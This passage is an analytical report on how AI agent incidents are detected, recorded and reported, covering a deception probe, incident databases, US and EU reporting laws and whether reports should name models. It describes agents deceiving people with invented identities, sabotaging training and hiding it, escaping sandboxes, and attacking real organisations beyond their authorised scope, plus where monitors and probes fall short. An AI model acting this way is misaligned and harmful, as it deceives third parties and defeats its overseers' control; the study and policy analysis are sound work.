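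A second experiment tested whether the probe could tell lies from honest statements when the text gives no clue, which no text monitor can do. The researchers used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One had the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and nothing in the words showed which model was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with a score of 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is a considerable advance, because earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in a similar test.

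The probe would still produce many false alarms in ordinary use. With 94% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate, it would catch 940 of the 1,000 deceptive conversations in the earlier example and wrongly flag 29,970 honest ones, so about 3% of the flagged conversations would be deceptive. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more lies. The probe is probably most useful as a fast first stage to select runs for a slower monitor to check.

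The comparison with text monitors also somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning or its basic instructions. The researchers withheld the reasoning to prepare for models whose reasoning is no longer informative, but developers today can usually read it. They also left Claude Opus 5.5 out of one of their main comparisons because it blocked too many of the requests. On BashArena, they asked the agent whether it had taken actions towards a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false alarms in long runs. Someone monitoring a real agent wouldn't know in advance which question to ask.

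Most of the training data is artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning. Almost none of the false statements came from the models the researchers then tested. In the agent tests, the model was instructed to pursue the side task, so it had something to conceal. Mythos 5 had no such instruction in the PyPI case and seems to have persuaded itself of its story about a simulation. A probe trained to detect statements that a model believes are false might not react to an excuse that the model partly believes.

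The definition also excludes deception that involves no false statement. Luna didn't tell job applicants that it was an AI, so there was no falsehood for a probe to detect, although the inserted question might have helped if someone had thought to ask about disclosure. The agent that denied hiding malicious code on GitHub fits the definition much better, because its earlier work contradicted what it told Demir. But AISI might not have been able to run such a probe itself, because reading activations requires access to the model's inner workings. For a closed model like Mythos 5, the developer normally has to run the probe or give the tester special access.

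## Incident databases and reporting laws: what is recorded and what is published

Companies don't disclose most of what their monitors catch. Outsiders learn about an incident when a journalist reports it, a user posts about it or the developer chooses to publish it. Since January 2026, California has also required developers to report some incidents to the state, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

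Two cases help show how much deception is recorded and published. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 invented people to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code. The furniture shop's agent told a customer that a table would arrive on Tuesday when its records gave a date in March. AISI's case was much more serious, but agents could tell lies like the shop agent's every day in ordinary use.

### Databases built from news stories

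The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, two of the main public collections, both take their incidents from news articles, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The AI Incident Database has entries for AISI's incident and for the policy that Cursor's support bot made up, which made the news because it angered customers. A single false delivery date would never make the news, so neither collection would record it.

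The AI Incident Database sorts incidents by sector, type of harm, risk area and whether the system was still in development. It also names the alleged developer and deployer, but this doesn't reliably identify the model. Its Replit entry lists Replit as both, so someone searching for incidents involving Anthropic's models could easily miss it. The database classifies technical causes from public information, so the categories are broad. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minority groups, where the recorded cause was "distributional bias". That label doesn't distinguish between bad training data and bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

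In the OECD's monitor, an AI system writes each incident's summary and the explanation of why it qualifies. Entries have fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI's task, but none for the model, so the model is identified only if the summary names it. OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* names Google's Gemini. A medical student in India had used it to create a fake influencer and made money from subscriptions and merchandise. OECD's *AI-Driven Catfishing Scam Leads to Financial and Property Loss in Georgia* doesn't name any AI system. It describes a man accused of using AI, voice-altering tools and stolen photos to trick another man into a false engagement, which cost the victim money and his vehicle.

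In both cases a person decided to deceive somebody and used AI as a tool. They belong in a database of harm involving AI, but they are not evidence of whether an agent would lie without being told to. The monitor lists them under the same headings as cases like Big sis Billie, so anyone who wants to count deception by agents has to read the summaries and sort them by hand. A field recording who chose the false statement (the operator, the agent or nobody) would solve much of this problem, though the correct entry for a case like MJ Rathbun's would be "unknown".

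Counting entries is also misleading because each entry is based on a news story, which may cover many incidents. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study that found almost 700 cases.

Evaluators also keep lists, with more technical detail. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (13 involving Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two more come from companies that shared them anonymously. METR could only list incidents that a developer had chosen to describe in enough detail, so these counts don't show how often one company's models misbehave compared with another's.

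### A search through three million posts

The study behind the OECD's entry, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), tried to avoid relying on news reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected screenshots and shared chat links that users had posted on X. The study looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user didn't intend. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs only covertness or an unintended goal, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction counts even if it never lies.

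The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, use a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a chat link. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, such as jokes and marketing. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts out of 9. It was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The researchers kept every post that scored at least 5 and merged posts about the same event.

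| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| After the first filter | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5. That score means scheming-related behaviour was more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report's credibility was in some doubt. None scored 9, and only MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh scored 8. According to the study, that attack went against the operator's intentions, though Shambaugh was less certain of this.

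The total of 698 depends heavily on the scoring. Two experts scored 52 test posts, and their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint verdict was slightly higher, at 0.77. This is a good result, but genuine cases are rare, so small error rates matter as much here as they do for developers' monitors. If Opus had wrongly passed 0.2% of the posts that reached it, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes.

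The trend is more reliable than the total. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and general complaints about AI by 1.3. If Opus had been wrong about a fixed share of posts, its mistakes would also have grown by a factor of only about 1.7. Growing discussion of scheming can't easily explain the rise either.

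A growing number of agents could explain it, though. OpenClaw became widely popular in late January 2026, shortly before the final month began, and many people started leaving agents to run on their own computers. The study doesn't measure how many agents were running or for how long, so it can't show whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave. The number of incidents matters to the people affected whatever the rate per agent, but a developer would need the rate to know whether its new model is worse than its old one.

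The sample is also self-selected. It contains incidents that somebody noticed, understood, screenshotted and posted on X, which probably favours programmers who watch an agent work in a terminal window. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines, because no single report is certain but a sudden cluster is worth investigating. The researchers didn't routinely contact the people who posted, and they relied mainly on the model's judgement of whether the evidence was plausible to catch faked screenshots.

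Self-selection is a particular problem for deception of third parties. The shop's customer could post a screenshot of the false promise but not the stock record that gave the date in March, so the post would look like an ordinary error and probably score below 5. Demir's case would not have appeared, because he thought he was arguing with a human and had no reason to mention AI. This method will miss more cases like his as agents get better at passing for people.

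### What a useful record would contain

Ezell and colleagues asked what an investigator would need in order to explain an agent's behaviour. They divide the causes into three kinds. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular job, including the task, the tools and whatever the agent reads during the job. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.

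AISI's incident had several kinds of cause. Mythos 5 was already prone to motivated reasoning. AISI gave it open internet access and, in some runs, a misconfigured prompt. The agent then misunderstood an email domain and decided to attack a stranger. A database entry that lists the cause only as "misaligned model" or "faulty test" would leave out most of this, and each cause suggests a different remedy for a different organisation to carry out.

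To tell these causes apart, investigators need three sorts of information that the databases lack:

- activity logs, with the instructions, the material the agent read, its reasoning and its actions, all with times
- details of the system, including the exact version of the model and settings such as the random seed, so that somebody can rerun the case
- information about the tools, including what they allowed the agent to do and what errors they returned

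Without the times of the commands, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether Replit's agent had tried to hide the deletion of Lemkin's database. News reports and official security notices rarely include such details. A flaw called EchoLeak allowed an attacker to extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them why the assistant had complied.

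Some of this material is private, so the framework separates what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators. Reports would always include the exact model version and basic facts about the tools, with logs redacted where necessary. The developer or deployer would keep the complete logs and hand them over if an incident needed further investigation.

That only works if the logs still exist. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. A customer who waits until March for the table could complain after the developer has deleted the conversation. The framework suggests keeping logs for longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, but selling furniture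 probably wouldn't count as riskier work.

### California's law

A law could compel developers to hand over what journalists and users can't see. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models, a term that covers four situations:

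- somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control of the model causes death or injury
- the model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

The deception clause also requires that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

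Deception of the developer is therefore the only kind that the law treats as reportable in itself. But the law lists "theft by false pretense" among the crimes that can create a catastrophic risk, so a fraud in which an unsupervised agent took more than $1 billion from the public would probably be reportable. A smaller fraud would not be, unless someone died or was hurt.

Mythos 5 deceived Demir and tried to deceive the maintainer, but it didn't deceive Anthropic. Deceiving AISI's staff wouldn't have counted either, because they were testers and not the developer. The exemption for evaluations may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to bring out this kind of deception, and AISI designed its test to measure hacking. AISI also found no real-world harm, so none of the other situations that require a report applies. Under the text of the law, Anthropic therefore had no duty to report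 the incident to California. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* nonetheless judged that this incident and the summer's other break-ins deserved sustained attention from policymakers, and rated them level 2 on its loss-of-control scale.

The shop's lie is even further from the threshold. The shop is an operator and has no duties under the law, and the model's developer would not have to report an incident involving a late table. The Big sis Billie case is more troubling because a man died, but it would be hard to call that a loss of control when Meta's own rules allowed its bots to say they were real people.

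The clause better fits behaviour like Gemini 3.1 Pro's in Anthropic's simulations, where the model secretly sabotaged a training run and left the change out of its report. If a model did that to its own developer during real work, and the sabotage made a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer would have to report it. The simulation itself would be exempt because the researchers built it to find such behaviour.

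A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A company that discovers a January incident in August can therefore still report it on time, so reporting depends a good deal on how hard developers look for incidents. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, but the law sets no penalty for smaller developers.

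The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to identify the model. A developer might well name it in the description, and officials could presumably ask which model it was, but the law doesn't require either of them to do so.

The public will see very little of what is reported in California. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law because the Legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share them with the governor, lawmakers, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" that leaves out trade secrets. CalMatters (2025) points out that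 readers therefore won't learn which models are involved. Because the threshold for reporting is so high, there may also be few incidents to aggregate, and the office would have to describe them vaguely to avoid identifying the developer.

### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four triggers as California's law, in almost the same words, including the clause on deceiving the developer. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act would not cover AISI's incident or the shop's lie, for the same reasons as in California.

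The main difference is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder to delay the deadline by leaving an investigation unfinished. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue, so a person deceived by an agent could not use this law to claim damages.

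New York's reports are also exempt from disclosure, even after the office passes them to another agency. The form has the same four fields, none of them for the model. From 2028 the office must send a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders, but the law doesn't require a public version. The report doesn't have to include anything more specific about the incidents than anonymised totals, though the office can add other information that it considers relevant to safety.

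Illinois followed in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate repeats the four triggers, so the two test cases have the same outcome. It requires reports within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Each report must contain the date, the reasons and a short description. Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the first anonymised summary is due by January 2029.

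From 2028, the Senate's version would require large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The other two states have no such requirement. The audit covers the company's safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore discover that a developer had no working way to identify critical incidents, which an incident report would not reveal.

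### The European Union

The EU's threshold for harm is much lower. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Deception counts if it leads to one of these results, although the definition doesn't mention it.

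Ezell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 to 15 days and object that an emergency response may need the information within hours or even minutes.

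Developers can use the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Its third draft already had them reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which is far more than the American forms require. Ezell and colleagues complained that nobody had explained how to do that analysis or what information to base it on. Under the final code, reports to regulators should also name the model involved, but neither the act nor the code requires anyone to publish them.

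| | Deadline | Who receives the report | What others can see | Model named in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised summary from 2027 | Not required |
| New York | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised summary from 2028 | Not required |
| Illinois (Senate version) | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised summary by 2029 | Not required |
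| EU, most capable models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No publication required | Yes, under the code |

AISI's incident would probably not count as serious in the EU either. It did no serious harm to anyone's health, property or infrastructure, and because the small software project defended itself successfully, it was at most a near miss. A lawyer might argue that the agent breached somebody's fundamental rights when it researched the maintainers and wrote to them under false names, but that would stretch the definition. The shop's lie may well break consumer law, but it isn't a serious incident, so no AI regulator would hear about it.

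The European rule could make a difference in a case like Big sis Billie. A similar death in the EU would arguably be an indirect result of the bot's assurance that it was real, and the rule doesn't require the company to have lost control of anything. The duty would apply only if the bot ran on a model in the systemic-risk class, and a companion bot can run on one too small to qualify.

The act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring. An agent like Luna could count as high-risk if it interviewed applicants in Europe. But the EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even after that, an applicant who mistook the agent for a person would have to show something more serious than embarrassment for the reporting rules to apply.

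### Reports from people outside the company

None of these laws required AISI to report, because the American duties fall on developers and the European ones on providers. AISI still named the model publicly on 4 August, a week after the alert. That was within California's 15-day limit but not the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. AISI also gave the public far more information than any of the official summaries will.

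A private evaluator that found the same behaviour might be less free to disclose it. California protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies that carry out evaluations get no protection from retaliation. An evaluator depends on the developer for access to the next model, and often needs the developer to remove safeguards so that it can test the model properly. A developer could therefore retaliate without suing, by refusing to do either.

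All three states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to read the public's. The public's reports must meet the same definition, which depends on facts that outsiders can seldom know, such as whether a model deceived its developer. Demir didn't even know there was an AI to report until AISI contacted him.

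## Should incident reports name the model?

People deceived by an agent seldom know which model it ran on, and companies that an agent has broken into seldom know either. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had got into its infrastructure, it could not say which model powered the system. Normally only the operator, the developer or an evaluator knows. The American reporting laws don't require the model's name, so these organisations mostly decide for themselves whether to publish it.

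### Who spoke first, and what they named

The Hugging Face attack came from agents in an OpenAI hacking test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had turned a software store inside OpenAI into a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI came forward the week after Hugging Face did and named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

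A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that no model planned for upcoming release was involved, and that the unnamed model was an internal prototype it had since deactivated. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that none of the models involved had been intended for the public. But one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released that same month, so OpenAI's statement was accurate only because Sol was no longer "upcoming". Readers could notice this because OpenAI had already named Sol. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to the prototype, which still has no public name.

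OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious PyPI package, which ran on 15 real computers, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company shared a name with the fictional target, and an internal research model broke into the third organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

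AISI named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 4 August. The same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, the evaluation company involved in Anthropic's incidents. Meta followed with a case in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model then exploited a flaw at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an incident involving a Google model.

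| Case | Who announced it first | Models named | Victims named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know the model | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype that did most of it | Yes |
| Anthropic's break-ins, including the one found in August | Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an early Opus 4.6, but not the internal research model | No |
| AISI's test | AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
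| Meta's test | Meta | None in Scientific American's account | None in Scientific American's account |

Developers and evaluators mostly named models that customers could use and left internal ones anonymous. This is more useful to customers than the reverse would be, but it means the model that drove the largest attack of the year remains unnamed.

Naming a model is also less useful if the name is hard to find. Henrys wrote in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* that AISI had not said which agent invented the people, and that Anthropic confirmed the agent was its own. But AISI's technical report names Mythos 5 in that case, in a passage Willison quotes.

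### Anthropic's July account and its September revision

Anthropic's incidents are a good test of what naming the model adds to a report, because the company published two different explanations of them. In July, it called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test) than to a failure of alignment. It also saw an encouraging pattern, in which its oldest model recognised a real target and carried on, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison, but the newest model's decision to stop was still one reason for its "cautious optimism".

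By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its claim about what the models believed. It had also replayed the moment when the newest model stopped, and the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of the replays. The most reassuring fact in the July account, that this model had stopped, was therefore probably luck. Outsiders could not have discovered this because Anthropic neither named nor released the model, which was internal.

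Naming the model did little by itself to correct the July account. Critics objected to the reasoning Anthropic quoted from the run, such as Mythos 5's argument that a computer clock showing 2026 proved the environment was staged. They could have made the same objection if the post had said only "a Claude model". The correction came from Anthropic's own experiments, which needed access that outsiders don't have.

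The model's name became important once there were other models to compare. In September, Anthropic tested eight released models on two kinds of simulated task. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, where the researchers counted runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. The other was ordinary technical work that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

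| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These figures let readers check Anthropic's conclusions. In July, the company suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The improvement is much clearer in the sandbox tasks. In its caption for those tasks, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to get out, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The company warns against using the results for precise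 rankings, since the results depend on how its automated auditor behaves. But a reader given only "one model" and "a newer model" could not have made any of these comparisons.

Anthropic also admitted a mistake in training one particular model, Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. A customer choosing between Mythos 5 and its successor would want to know about this mistake.

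### What users and researchers can do with a name

An operator who knows which model misbehaved can choose precautions that suit that model. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 attack, the model went on to engage with the real company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an operator's note prohibiting access cut it to zero. Operators who use Opus 4.7 for security work therefore have good reason to state clearly which systems it may access.

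This precaution is less dependable with Mythos 5, which kept attacking in AISI's replays even when its notes listed the maintainer as outside the authorised targets. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. The reminder's effect faded similarly in the other two incidents Anthropic studied closely. An operator using Mythos 5 would do better to block outside connections than to add another instruction.

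Other researchers can also test a named model if they can get access to it. In AISI's simulated exercises, attempted attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' growing ability may partly explain the increase. Readers could not have seen this trend in a summary that left out the models' names.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much harder it is to find the cause of an incident without access to the model. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the attack, and none of its eight released models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This result is a useful clue about the cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the prototype behind the real attack.

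### What "17 of 19" does and doesn't show

Several news reports on AISI's test said that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Without the number of runs for each model, readers can't tell whether Mythos 5 behaved worse or AISI tested it more. Most of the 17 came from the one agent that pursued the maintainer, so the count partly measures how active that agent was.

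Counting runs is better, and AISI published the numbers needed to do that. The intervals in the table show which true rates are reasonably compatible with each result, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
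| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Counting runs hardly changes the ratio between the two named models. Mythos 5 took 8.5 times as many actions as Sol, and its rate per run was about seven times as high. The table mainly helps by showing how little evidence there is. If the two models had been equally prone to this behaviour, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was worse in this test.

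But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. If four of Mythos 5's nine bad runs depended on those accounts and would otherwise have gone as intended, five would remain, and chance would produce a gap as large as five to one about 22% of the time. Such a gap would be weak evidence that the models differ. The flawed prompts add uncertainty, because AISI's blog post doesn't say how evenly they were spread across the models.

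The table provides almost no evidence about how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with the other five models, because one bad run in 35 and none in 44 could easily come from the same underlying rate. It also doesn't show that those five have low rates. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to 34%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

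AISI's repeat tests of Mythos 5 strengthen the case against it. In the simulated exercises, it attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results confirm the earlier ranking of the two models with more data on each, but only for hacking tasks with the usual filters off.

A very large denominator can have the opposite effect and make incidents look rarer than they are. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 work out at one in 23,501. But the 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the company doesn't say how many had a working connection. In runs without one, Claude had no chance to attack a stranger. The search also missed the January incident. To calculate a meaningful rate, a developer would have to count the runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to do harm.

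### When the set-up is partly to blame

Some researchers think attention should be on the people who built the tests. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In every case, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents.

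The best example against naming the model is Anthropic's fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts it kept looking for a way to finish the task, and it broke into a third party's machine. The break-in was still wrong, but a headline saying that Opus 4.6 had hacked a third party would leave out that Anthropic had given it no way to stop.

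Lemieux and Abouzeid make a broader version of this argument. They think the term "misalignment" keeps attention on the developer and away from the registries, platforms and others whose controls also failed. In the cases they studied, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and had a forbidden one available. They would divide responsibility for prevention, which they distinguish from blame, among developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms.

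The set-up's role in an incident is not a good reason to leave the model out of the report. In AISI's simulated exercises, some models attacked often and others never did, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic eventually reached a similar view of its own incidents, calling the configuration error the proximate cause but saying it exposed a second failure in the models.

A report that named only the model would be misleading, though, and so would one that named only the fault in the test. In July, Anthropic named two of its models and the supplier, Irregular, so when OpenAI disclosed its own case in August, readers could see that both developers had run into trouble with the same supplier. In both cases the fictional target shared its name with a real business.

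Naming a model can also lead people to judge it too soon. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, told Henrys that Mythos 5 had acted "with apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". AISI had just said it couldn't yet establish this. Leaving out the name would have made that quotation less damaging to Anthropic, but so would stating clearly, next to the name, what AISI didn't yet know.

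### Whether naming discourages reports

The most serious drawback of naming the model may be that some organisations report less. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer could respond to bad publicity by refusing AISI access to its next model. Developers also choose how hard to search their own records for incidents.

AISI's experience is mildly reassuring. Anthropic publicly thanked the institute after it named Mythos 5, and shared findings with it during the investigation. AISI later tested newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a government institute has more influence than a small company that depends on developers for its work, and nobody can count the reports that other evaluators decided not to publish.

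Naming the model can also hurt the most open companies. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records. If it hadn't looked, two of the victims might never have found out, and three of its models would have had a cleaner public record. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that the record they studied depends on what is disclosed, so a company with few named incidents may be careful, secretive or not looking.

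Hiding the models' names wouldn't solve this problem, because readers would still know which company had published the report. It would help more if every developer had to state how many transcripts it searched, over what period and by what method, even when it found nothing. A company that searched 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents would then look better than one that searched a few thousand and reported none. Companies would also have less to gain from keeping quiet if they all had the same duty to report.

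The commentators mentioned by Pinsent Masons suspected the opposite, that companies like this kind of attention. A company could try to benefit from a frightening story about its product, but the most boastful phrase in any of these disclosures, "an even more capable pre-release model", was about a model that OpenAI didn't name. A vague description can make a company sound impressive, while naming the model at least lets others test whether it deserves its reputation.

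### Protecting victims and withholding methods

An incident report can name the model without identifying the victims. AISI's diagram of the attack on the maintainer, reproduced by Willison, uses labels instead of names for the fake accounts and for Demir, who is "PERSON_C". Journalists found the project anyway because the exchange had taken place on a public website, and Demir chose to speak to Reuters, but neither depended on AISI naming Mythos 5.

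Anthropic kept the victims' names out of both accounts. It published the full PyPI transcript with light redactions, but held back the others in July to protect the organisations involved. A harder case would be an agent attacking the only customer known to be testing an unreleased model. Naming the model would then identify the customer, so it would be reasonable to delay naming it.

The risk from publishing methods depends mostly on how much technical detail a report includes. An attacker learns little from reading that Mythos 5 invented a reviewer, since human hackers have tried similar tricks, but could learn a lot from a description of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. Naming the model might conceivably direct criminals to the one most likely to help them. This risk is smaller for a model sold with filters against hacking than for an open model that anyone can run without them.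 Developers of open models therefore have a better reason to withhold instructions that make an attack repeatable. Hiding the model's name would also keep the warning from operators who need it.

### How aviation and software security handle names

Aviation has separate systems for confidential reports and public investigations. In the United States, a pilot who makes a mistake or notices a danger can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database. The regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report naming the airline and the exact type of aircraft. American law bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits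 for damages, which makes it easier for the board to write frankly about causes.

NASA's aviation incident reporting system keeps the reporter's identity confidential, but its public entries usually still give the type of aircraft, because safety analysts want to see when similar problems recur on one type. An AI reporting system could similarly withhold the identity of the employee or evaluator who reported an incident and still name the model.

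The analogy with aviation fails when the developer files the report. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so naming the type doesn't reveal which airline had the problem, whereas naming a model identifies its developer. Aviation's experience therefore supports naming the model when an evaluator, an operator or an employee files the report. It is less useful for deciding how to keep developers willing to report on themselves.

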